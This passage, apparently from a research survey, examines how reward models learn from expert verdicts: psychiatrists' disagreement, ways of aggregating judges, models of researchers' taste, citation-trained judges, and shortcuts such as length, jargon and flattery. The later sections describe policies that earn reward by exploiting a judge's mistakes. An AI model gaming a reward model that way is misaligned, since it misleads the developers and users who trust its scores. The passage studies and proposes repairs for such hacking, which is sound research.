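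Another measure in the study, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 2, another gave every reply a 3 and a third gave every reply a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, although none of them had ranked any reply above another. C came close to giving every reply the same score. A learner could infer from C's ratings that C disapproves of nearly all the replies, but almost nothing about which ones C would prefer.

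A separate problem is that the harm ratings are ambiguous. The paper describes the five-point scales as running from worst to best, but also says that higher harm scores mean more potential harm. C's average of more than 4.7 on both harm factors could therefore mean that C saw great danger or hardly any.

The three psychiatrists were all trained in the United States and can't represent the profession. The researchers present their result as proof that such disagreement can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The psychiatrists also saw replies without the rest of the conversation or any patient history. Psychiatrist B said that each of them had to picture who was receiving the reply: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

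Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would help, because they see no correct answer for it to uncover and think it might only make the experts conform to one another. For boundaries, though, a developer could replace the broad rating with two narrow questions: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about which of these a reply should do, but the developer could then see that disagreement and decide how to handle it.

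There is a little evidence that narrower questions help. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors each played the patient in the same ten scenarios, and researchers checked whether primary care doctors and two AI systems ranked in the same order with both actors. Scores on criteria written for each case were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. But narrow questions turn an expert's verdict into a rubric, with a rubric's usual gaps.

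### Other panels of experts

In HealthBench, a large collection of graded replies to medical questions, physicians judge only whether a reply meets one written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the answers were "met", two physicians would disagree about 35% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is roughly 0.4.

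Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians were about equally strict. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in answers, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 82% mostly to inconsistency and to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases. But their model has no term for the case itself, so this remainder also includes real differences in quality between replies.

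The odds that the physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a user's message was ambiguous or left out information as when it had no such uncertainty. When the message was complete but medicine had no firm answer, the odds were no higher. Supplying the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

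Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the borderline ones. Part of this pattern results from the analysis itself, which used the physicians' own verdicts to measure how good each reply was. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on Chinese medical cases and reports a similar pattern without that circularity. Many of its hard cases were plausible replies that left something important implicit, such as when to go to an emergency department.

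More time and effort do not guarantee agreement either. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as reports and slide decks, some made by people and some by AI systems. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts wrote detailed justifications. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader that the researchers trained on the task agreed with them 66% of the time.

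Perhaps the best-known test of expert agreement comes from peer review. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently assess about a tenth of the submitted papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, so random choices would have produced disagreement on 37.5%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.33. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment with many more papers in 2021 and got a similar result. Reviewers give reasons at length, so a lack of reasons can't explain their disagreement.

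These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. Still, none of them would justify treating one expert's verdict on a close case as the right answer.

### Deleting disagreement

Developers often remove contested items. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators say which of two replies was better, and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3. Agreement on the raw verdicts was 0.489, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. They kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also removing pairs with an average score close to zero raised it to 0.878.

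The higher figures describe the data left after cleaning, not the judges. Removing the outliers is reasonable if they were careless mistakes, and the cleaned data trained a reward model that led a public ranking at the time. The annotators were also not experts in a contested field. If a developer cleaned the psychiatrists' ratings in the same way, the data would lose many of the replies about suicide and psychosis, and the reward model would have to extrapolate from ratings of safer subjects to score such replies.

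### What an average rewards

Averaging experts' ratings keeps the items they disagree on, but can favour a reply that no expert would choose. Suppose a user writes that they can't go on, and two psychiatrists rate three replies on a scale that allows half marks. The first reply gives a crisis line number and little else. The second stays with the user's feelings and asks what has happened. The third does some of each, in bland general terms.

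| Reply | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Conversation | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Bland mixture | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The bland reply gets the highest average score, although it is no expert's first choice. A policy trained on the average will learn to write more replies like it.

Sometimes that is the right result. If a mark of 1 means that a reply is dangerous, it makes sense to choose one that neither psychiatrist considers dangerous. But the average doesn't apply that principle consistently. If the bland reply's marks were 2.5 each, it would drop to last place, even though it would still be the only reply that neither psychiatrist gave a 1. A developer who wants to avoid replies that any expert rates very low should rank replies by their lowest mark. Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice because it determines which mistakes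 a system will make and who will suffer from them.

Comparisons give a different result. A prefers the crisis line to the mixture and the mixture to the conversation, and B has the opposite order. Each reply in a pair gets one vote, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score. The bland mixture gains no advantage, but the votes again don't record how strongly A and B hold their preferences.

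Averaging marks also gives more influence to people who use more of the scale. If A's marks run from 1 to 5 and B's only from 3 to 4, A will decide most of the close cases. A developer can put both psychiatrists' marks on a common scale before averaging them, but this assumes that B's narrow range is a habit of marking, when B may think the replies are much alike.

### Estimating who is reliable

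If some judges are better than others, their verdicts should count for more. With three judges or more, a developer can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. Take yes-or-no questions, and define a judge's *edge* as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfection an edge of 1. If errors are independent, then for any two judges

2 × agreement − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

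Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two results that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge: 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for this in 1979. It also allows for judges who make one kind of mistake more than another. A program starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict on each item. It estimates each judge's error rates against those answers, works out the answers again with more weight on the accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p /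 (1 − p)). The weights are then 2.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so A outvotes B and C together.

The method assumes that every item has one right answer and that judges make their errors independently. Neither assumption suits the psychiatrists. If two of them shared an outlook and the third did not, the program would rate the third as inaccurate because the other two agreed. It would then report high confidence in answers that reflected the majority's outlook.

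### Whether the weights help

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tests whether developers should drop weak judges or keep them. The main experiments use 38 to 174 judges, depending on the test, and all are language models or reward models. The items are pairs of replies with known right answers. Li uses half the pairs to fit a formula that turns the panel's votes into probabilities, and checks the probabilities on the other half.

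In all four tests, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. Weak judges can help because the items they dissent on tend to be hard, and because the verdicts of a judge known to be usually wrong can be reversed. Weighting the votes also helped. On one test, JudgeBench, the loss was 0.013 with the Dawid-Skene method and 0.022 when every vote counted equally.

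The size of these effects needs confirming. On JudgeBench, fitting the formula also raised accuracy from 74% to almost 100%. The formula takes a single score for each pair and has three adjustable numbers, so it can shift the dividing line between the two answers but can't add any information about the pair. A gain that large could arise if nearly every pair in the data had the same correct answer, because the formula could then do well by always giving that answer.

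Li also reports a null result on six collections of preferences in which no reply is objectively right. Some of the judges were people, including ordinary chatbot users. Li gave comparisons more or less weight according to signs of their quality, such as the judge's English proficiency or likely fatigue. Weighting by the best of these signs made no meaningful difference to predictions in four collections and made predictions worse in the other two.

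The Dawid-Skene method weights judges rather than single comparisons, so this null result is not evidence against it. Li says that estimating each judge's reliability did improve predictions on this kind of data. The null result also doesn't directly contradict the gains that Kaufmann and colleagues got from agreement between judges, because they used agreement to decide how far apart two scores should be. None of these experiments shows what happens with three or four human experts and no known answers, which is when a developer would most want weights.

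### Reversing an expert's verdicts

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn the weights and the reward model together. They give each expert a trust value t and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−t(r(A) − r(B)))

When t is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When t is 0, the expert chooses at random, and the choices have no effect on the reward model. When t is below 0, the expert tends to choose the worse item, and the reward model learns from the opposite of each verdict. The experts don't need to judge the same pairs, which matters when their time is expensive.

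The verdicts alone can't determine whether a higher reward means better or worse behaviour. If every reward and every trust value changed sign, the formula would predict the same choices, but the policy would pursue the worst behaviour instead of the best. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything. The first step of training then follows the majority, and later steps reinforce that direction.

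In simulations with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three who reversed every preference, it found the wrong direction in all 200. Its success rate with the reliable majority fell to 36% when the reward model began with large random scores.

All the experts in these experiments were programs with access to the true reward, and most of the tasks involved simulated robots. A real expert is unlikely to prefer the worse option consistently, except perhaps by mixing up the ends of a scale. But the verdicts of an expert with a minority outlook could look much the same, particularly if a developer collected verdicts only on pairs that experts disagree about. The method might then train a policy on the reverse of a competent psychiatrist's verdicts.

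### One model for each outlook

A developer could follow Gu and colleagues, who trained a separate reward model for each of their two researchers, and train one for each psychiatrist, or for each group with a shared outlook, instead of looking for a single answer. Each model would then represent a standard that somebody actually holds. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, and keeping that statement with their ratings.

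Separate models also have drawbacks. Each one learns from fewer verdicts, and an expert's careless mistakes are no longer offset by other experts' verdicts. Attributing a verdict to an expert's outlook can also excuse a plain error. A psychiatrist who approves a dangerous dose is mistaken under any clinical philosophy, and planted items should be able to expose the mistake.

Repeated items can help a developer decide whether to average the marks. If the psychiatrists mostly give the same marks the second time but still differ from one another, they are applying different standards, and averaging would hide that difference. If they differ from their own earlier marks as much as from their colleagues', most of the disagreement is inconsistency, and averaging is right. Jafari and colleagues would have learned a good deal about which kind of disagreement they had from even fifty repeated replies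 for each psychiatrist.

A developer can also compromise between one model and several by training a single model on everyone's verdicts to predict how each expert would judge. The model then learns what the experts have in common from all of their verdicts. In *jury learning*, one of the methods that Jafari and colleagues suggest, the developer chooses which of the modelled experts sit on the panel, and so still has to decide, explicitly, which outlooks to include.

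A crisis line could choose psychiatrists who share its approach, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious group to choose, because its next user may be in danger or merely curious. Jafari and colleagues leave open how a system could switch outlooks during a conversation. For now, they suggest that when experts disagree about a kind of reply, the system can act more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

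## Can a model learn an expert's judgement from verdicts alone?

A model trained on an expert's verdicts can predict that expert's next verdicts much better than chance, as experiments on research ideas and on literary prose have shown. It is less clear what such a model has learned, or whether a policy trained on its predictions produces work the expert prefers.

### Two researchers' marks

Gu and colleagues' research-ideas system is a direct test, because two of its reward models each learned from one person's unexplained marks. The data consisted of 400 requests from users of a service called Hypogenic AI and 400 ideas from each of five language models. Gu and colleagues trained each reward model on the marks for 320 requests and tested it on the other 80.

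The test uses pairs of ideas for the same request. The reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the idea the researcher marked higher. Pairs with equal marks don't count, so random guessing would get half right.

| Reward model trained on | PhD 1's pairs in the right order | PhD 2's pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1's marks | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2's marks | 74.7% | 80.0% |
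| GPT-5.6 Terra's scores | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's scores | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The reward models predicted each researcher's judgements best when trained on that researcher's own marks, but the advantage was small. For PhD 1, the model trained on PhD 2's marks scored less than 2 points below the model trained on PhD 1's own. Its improvement over the 50% expected by chance was 93% as large. For PhD 2, the model trained on PhD 1's marks achieved 82% of the improvement. Most of what the reward models learned therefore applied to both researchers, and a smaller part was specific to each.

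The common part may be the taste of one lab rather than of a whole field. Gu and colleagues used two PhD students from their own lab in a pilot study. If the same students took part in the main study, the reward models may have learned that lab's preferences.

Reward models trained on language models' scores did much worse on the researchers' pairs. A developer who used Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of PhD 2 would have got a reward model that did slightly worse than chance on PhD 2's pairs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the language models scored ideas under seven headings and their reward models also received the background literature. Still, the reward models trained on Gemini's and Haiku's scores were nearly interchangeable on Gemini's pairs, scoring 91.9% and 91.3%.

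*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* distinguishes shared from personal taste in its method. It describes each research proposal by six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. A program first learns how a research community tends to weigh these criteria, then adjusts the weights to one person. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and some made opposite choices on the same pair when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion. The program needs the shared weights as a starting point because 15 comparisons provide so little information.

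### Checking the accuracy figures

The accuracies in the table are probably a little too high. Gu and colleagues trained each reward model on the marks for up to 12 passes, kept the version that did best on the 80 test requests, and reported its accuracy on those same requests. That version may have done best partly by luck, which would inflate its reported accuracy.

This procedure also favours each researcher's own reward model. Gu and colleagues chose the version of that model for its fit to the researcher's marks, but the version of the rival model for its fit to someone else's. Five ideas make ten pairs, so the 80 requests contain at most 800 pairs. PhD 1's own model led PhD 2's by at most about 15 pairs, which could be luck. PhD 2's own model led by up to 43, which is harder to attribute to luck. A third set of requests, kept back until the end, would have allowed a fairer comparison.

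The reward models may also have learned to recognise which language model wrote an idea rather than to judge the idea itself. The five language models that wrote the ideas ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Gu and colleagues hid the writers' names from the researchers, but a reward model could learn to tell the writers apart by style. If PhD 2 usually preferred ideas from the stronger writers, the reward model could then order many pairs correctly without assessing any idea. Gu and colleagues don't report how accurately the writer alone would predict PhD 2's preferences.

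### Did the researchers prefer the results?

Each reward model then supplied the rewards for training a policy. For the request about environments in which language models learn to use tools, the untrained policy proposed a framework of changing environments with several agents. After training with the reward model for Haiku's taste, the policy proposed a controlled experiment to test whether agents learn better when explicit rules govern how the environment changes. The reward model scored the first idea 3.27 and the second 4.64.

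A rise in these scores can't show that the ideas improved, because training aims to raise the scores. Gu and colleagues therefore asked the two PhD researchers to choose between ideas from their own policy and ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 chose the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30.

Neither result is clearly different from chance. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the policy's idea at least 19 times in 30 with 10% probability, and at least 17 times with 29% probability. Together the researchers chose the policy's idea in 36 of 60 pairs, and coin tosses would pick it at least that often about 8% of the time. The results don't rule out a strong preference either. The 95% interval for the true win rate is 46% to 78% for PhD 1 and 39% to 73% for PhD 2. If the true rate were 60%, each researcher would need to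 judge about 200 pairs to have a good chance of showing a preference.

The language models each judged 76 pairs and chose the idea from their own policy 46, 52 and 43 times. Only Gemini's 52 is far above the 38 expected by chance.

Beating GPT-4.1 also wouldn't show that a policy had learned one person's taste, since its ideas might simply be better. A better test would ask PhD 1 to choose between ideas from their own policy and PhD 2's. Gu and colleagues ran this test only with the language models. Each of the three models compared ideas from its own policy with ideas from each of the other two, using 30 pairs per rival. In all six comparisons the judge preferred its own policy, and the rival won between 3% and 37% of pairs. That supports the method when the judge is a language model, but nobody has shown the same for a person.

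Gu and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time from the policy trained for GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra then compared the resulting ideas with those from the complete system.

| Part removed | Terra preferred the complete system |
|---|---|
| Penalties based on five written quality criteria | 69 of 76 pairs (91%) |
| Taste reward | 51 of 76 pairs (67%) |
| Rewriting ideas in plain prose before scoring | 45 of 76 pairs (59%) |

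The taste reward helped, but losing the written criteria hurt the results far more. The plain rewriting may have made no difference, since 45 out of 76 could be due to chance.

These results may not carry over to the PhD researchers. Terra's taste was a sum of scores for qualities that the written criteria also cover, such as novelty, feasibility and significance. Gu and colleagues didn't train a policy for either researcher without the taste reward, so the written criteria alone might have produced the wins over GPT-4.1, with no contribution from the researchers' 4,000 marks.

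### A judge trained on citations

Two thousand marks are very little data for a model, even though they are a lot of work for one person. Tong, Li and colleagues got far more for *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) by treating citations as a research community's verdicts. They started with 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

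The judge is a generative reward model, which predicts from the two papers' titles, abstracts and dates which one has more citations.

Tong and colleagues tested it on another 1,000 pairs with wider gaps in citations. They presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, so these figures are hard to compare with those for the PhD researchers.

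Training raised the score of the largest judge, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The judge's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on computer science, and the trained judge did better on mathematics and physics. Training on citation data let a fairly small model match a strong general one, but not clearly surpass it.

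The judge did more than memorise which papers became famous. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered. Some of these papers appeared after the underlying model's release, so they can't have been in its original training data either. On 194 pairs of such papers, the judge scored 81.4%, compared with 69.6% for the underlying model. Accuracy also improved when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, which makes it less likely that the judge relied on recognising famous groups. The judge scored lower on biology, a field missing from its training, with 70.6% on 160 pairs.

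Tong and colleagues next trained policies to propose follow-up ideas to recent papers. For each paper, a policy wrote several ideas, and a smaller version of the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

In a majority vote, three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) preferred the larger policy's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 papers. However, a policy trained with a judge that had never learned from citations also beat the untrained version, for 73.0% of papers, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data.

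The panel of three language models judged these ideas by predicting which would receive more citations, using the same instructions that the judge followed during the policy's training. No researcher judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real papers report finished work, and a proposal with an impressive abstract may turn out to be impossible to carry out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not fully reflect an idea's potential.

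### Expert judgement or popularity

Tong and colleagues justify using citations by appealing to Hume's view that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of qualified judges. But Hume thought few people qualified, and anyone who publishes a paper can cite another. People also cite papers to criticise them, to fill in background or because they used a dataset. And because they can see which papers everyone else cites, their choices are no more independent than the opinions of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

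The judge's written reasoning often reads more like a forecast of popularity than an assessment of quality. In one example, it compares the two papers' publication dates, how long each topic is likely to matter, and "citation momentum".

Tests on other signals leave the question open. Tong and colleagues came closest to testing expert verdicts when they tried the 30-billion-parameter judge on reviewers' ratings for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It scored 88.5%, but they used only the highest-rated and lowest-rated tenth of each year's papers, after removing those on which the reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident. The two papers in a comparison typically differed by about 6 points on a 10-point scale. The judge can tell papers that reviewers admired from papers they disliked, but the test left out the close cases, on which experts themselves disagree. The judge did almost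 as well, at 86.3%, on Altmetric scores, which measure attention in places such as social media and the news.

A much broader study found more direct evidence that popularity and expert selection differ. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts along with records of how people received them, such as acceptances, prizes, citations and votes. They searched for written criteria that predicted each kind of success. For academic papers, they ranked the criteria by how well each predicted citations and then by how well each predicted prizes. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47.

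A judge trained on citations should therefore suit developers who want ideas that other researchers will take up. There is less reason to use it to predict what a prize committee would admire, and citation counts can't show whether a paper's conclusions are true.

### Professional writers' edits

Literary prose can't be tested the way an experiment can, so the judgement of accomplished writers is about the closest thing to a standard. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, each made up of a language model's original and a professional's edit of it. They assumed that the edit was always better, and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The edits are demonstrations, but the reward models were given them as verdicts on which paragraph was better and by how much, with no explanation of what the writer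 had disliked.

They tested the reward model on pairs from five collections. Its average accuracy was 74.3%, but the average hides large differences.

| Pairs to judge | Trained reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Stories, including AI and human work | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Human text against human text | 67.3% | 47.3% |
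| AI text against AI text, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The detector, a commercial program called Pangram, estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It doesn't assess writing quality, but it averaged 65.0% because in many pairs the human text was also the better one. It failed when people had written both texts. The trained reward model got 67.3% of those pairs right, so it had learned more than how to detect machine-written text. But OpenAI's o1, a language model of that period, scored 68.7% on the same pairs without training on the writers' edits.

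The reward model did no better than chance at predicting the public's choices. The public's verdicts may be noisier than the writers', or ordinary readers may want something different.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested the reward model on new work. Language models wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and a program produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the texts in sets of three, and three of them ranked each set. A set contained the draft, the edit the reward model scored highest, and an edit chosen at random from those that outscored the draft. The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26.

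The reward model agreed with the writers' preferences 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores for the two texts were more than 1 point apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. A developer could therefore rely on the reward model when the scores are far apart and send the close cases to a person.

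This evidence is stronger than the PhD researchers' choices because it rests on 300 expert rankings of new texts, and those experts had not supplied the training data as a single panel's fixed answers. But it concerns a narrow task, removing the clichés and padding typical of language models in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their reward model did not fully capture what makes good human writing better. To teach the model this, they added paragraphs by five award-winning authors and scored each one 10. Nobody had judged those paragraphs individually, so the scores reflected the authors' reputations.

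### What a correct prediction proves

If a model predicts an expert's new verdicts better than chance, the verdicts must at least partly follow a pattern that the model can find in the items. For some purposes, prediction is enough. An editor with 500 submissions may be glad of a program that puts the 50 most likely acceptances at the top, whatever it bases the order on.

The pattern a model learns may not be the one the expert follows, as the success of the AI-text detector shows. Higher accuracy on the same kind of pairs wouldn't show that the model had learned the expert's standard, because a different standard that usually agrees with it would give the same answer on most pairs. A better test would change one feature of the text at a time. Chakrabarty and colleagues came close to this when they took drafts that had each received about eight expert edits and applied the edits one by one.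 The reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, though it had trained only on unedited and fully edited versions. But each edit may also have made the text sound less machine-written, so the detector's score might have improved in the same way.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether verdicts teach a model anything that written criteria leave out. They fitted one model to scores on written criteria and automatic checks, and trained another on the full texts as well. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, they measured how often each model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one. With 144 criteria, the first model did so 67% of the time, and they estimated that finding more criteria would barely help. The second model did so about 73% of the time, even after they allowed for irrelevant features that might have inflated its score.

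The two models sometimes chose different papers as the most likely to succeed. When only one of them picked the actual winner, the model trained on full texts was right about twice as often as the other for conference acceptance, and more than four times as often for citations. These results fit McDowell's view that a list of rules never fully captures good judgement. But Spangher and colleagues decline to claim that the model has acquired people's unspoken knowledge. They can rule out only the alternative explanations they tested.

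They also found that written criteria captured experts' selections better than they captured crowds' votes. For editors' lists of the best stories, the criteria did as well as the full model, but for stories rated by crowds, they captured only 57% of what the full model could predict. An expert who gives no reasons may therefore be following a standard that somebody could write down, in which case training on the verdicts might be convenient but unnecessary.

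Nobody knows how close any of these models came to the best possible score, because the studies don't report how often the experts would have repeated their own verdicts. PhD 1's reward model got 23% of pairs wrong, perhaps because it hadn't learned PhD 1's taste, because it never received the background papers, or because PhD 1 would have marked some of those ideas differently a week later.

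## What goes wrong when a system is trained to win verdicts?

Training on verdicts can fail even when every verdict in the data is right. A reward model may learn a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with good verdicts in the training data but isn't what the judge was judging. A policy may also learn to get better verdicts than its work deserves by exploiting the reward model's or the judge's mistakes. Well-chosen extra verdicts can correct a shortcut, but they do harm if they come from a judge whose mistakes the policy already exploits.

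### Several explanations for the same verdicts

Suppose an editor compares answers to questions about tax and always picks the more accurate one.

| Pair | Was the chosen answer more accurate? | Was it longer? | Was it the only one with a list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy and length each explain all four verdicts. If the next pair sets a short, correct answer against a long, wrong one, a reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length will rank the two answers differently. A developer can't tell from the first four verdicts which of these models they have.

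More verdicts help only if they include pairs on which the explanations disagree. Suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 900 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that only counted words would match the editor 90% of the time, and it would do about as well on new pairs from the same source. The best reward model for research ideas achieved 80%. The other 100 verdicts are evidence against the word-counting explanation, but they could be mistaken for careless errors by the editor.

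Length can be a useful signal for a reward model, which often can't check a tax rule but can easily measure how long an answer is. In these data, longer answers do tend to be more accurate. But length stops being evidence of accuracy once a policy is trained on that signal, because adding words is much easier than getting the rules right. Oprea and Bâra warn that reward models may come to favour longer or more polite responses in this way. Weaker models may be more prone to this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller language models relied more on simple features such as length.

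### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a reward model uses a feature by changing that feature and leaving the rest of the answer alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

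A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that both texts had traces of rewriting. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise helping to keep blood pressure healthy was paired with a jargon version that used the term "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict was the standard.

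The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of verdicts. The models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. For padded answers, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%. Across the five features, the models' scores did not match the human majority's preference in 39.4% of pairs.

A strong preference for a feature isn't always a fault, because people may share it. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less than people did. Flattery was a serious problem for general language models acting as judges, which chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

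The human standard is weak for some features. The published agreement figures imply that all three people agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language research, but they also knew what the study was testing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the human judges had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that training can magnify a small imbalance in the verdicts into a strong preference. The figures fit that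 explanation, but training a reward model on balanced verdicts and checking whether the preference disappears would test it more directly.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a repair that uses new pairs made from old ones. They take a pair in which neither answer has the feature, add the feature to the rejected answer, and keep the original verdict. A reward model trained on these pairs learns that a feature such as jargon doesn't make a bad answer better. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

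| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Only the results for vagueness and jargon clearly improved.

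The repair's design helps explain the weaker results. The added feature always appears in the rejected answer, so the new pairs teach a reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. That works for padding, which hardly anyone wants, but it does harm when people have good reason to like the feature. They often do with lists, and experts writing for other experts may want jargon.

Developers can also remove a suspected shortcut from the text before the reward model scores it, as Gu and colleagues did by rewriting research ideas in plain prose. Both methods require someone to suspect the shortcut first.

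### Looking for shortcuts that nobody has named

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose the features that a reward model responds to, without giving it a list to choose from. This "explainer" reads two answers to the same prompt, is told which scored higher, and suggests what the higher-scoring answer did, such as breaking the solution into ordered steps.

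Each suggestion is then tested with two edits. A second language model adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that one's. Suggestions that pass both tests are used as preferred examples for training the explainer further, and those that fail are used as rejected examples.

He and colleagues tried three explainers on three reward models. After training, between 38% and 48% of the explainers' suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which received no such training. The training helped, but more than half of the suggestions still failed. A developer should therefore test a plausible account of why a reward model prefers an answer before accepting it.

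From 50 pairs of answers, the method turned up six suspicious features in one reward model:

- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning uses beyond the question
- more forceful wording
- adding precise-looking uncertainty.

In one example, "you can expect around 70% accuracy" is changed to add that the writer has roughly 80–90% confidence in the estimate. The test shows that a feature affects the score, but it can't show whether the feature is a shortcut. An uncertainty range improves a forecast if the range is right but adds nothing if the writer made it up, so someone who knows the field has to go through the list of features.

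He and colleagues used the six features to build a repair set much like Bharadwaj and colleagues' and retrained all three reward models on it. For comparison, they also retrained each model on an equal number of ordinary verdicts. One test measures resistance to *reward hacking*, or earning reward without doing what the developer intended. The first model's score rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted pairs, and to 74.8% with ordinary verdicts. The second model's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with the targeted pairs, and to 76.2% with ordinary verdicts. Extra data alone therefore accounted for well over half of the improvement in these two models. The third, which started higher, gained only about 1 point. On a separate test of bias, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain in the first two models.

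### Searching too hard for a high score

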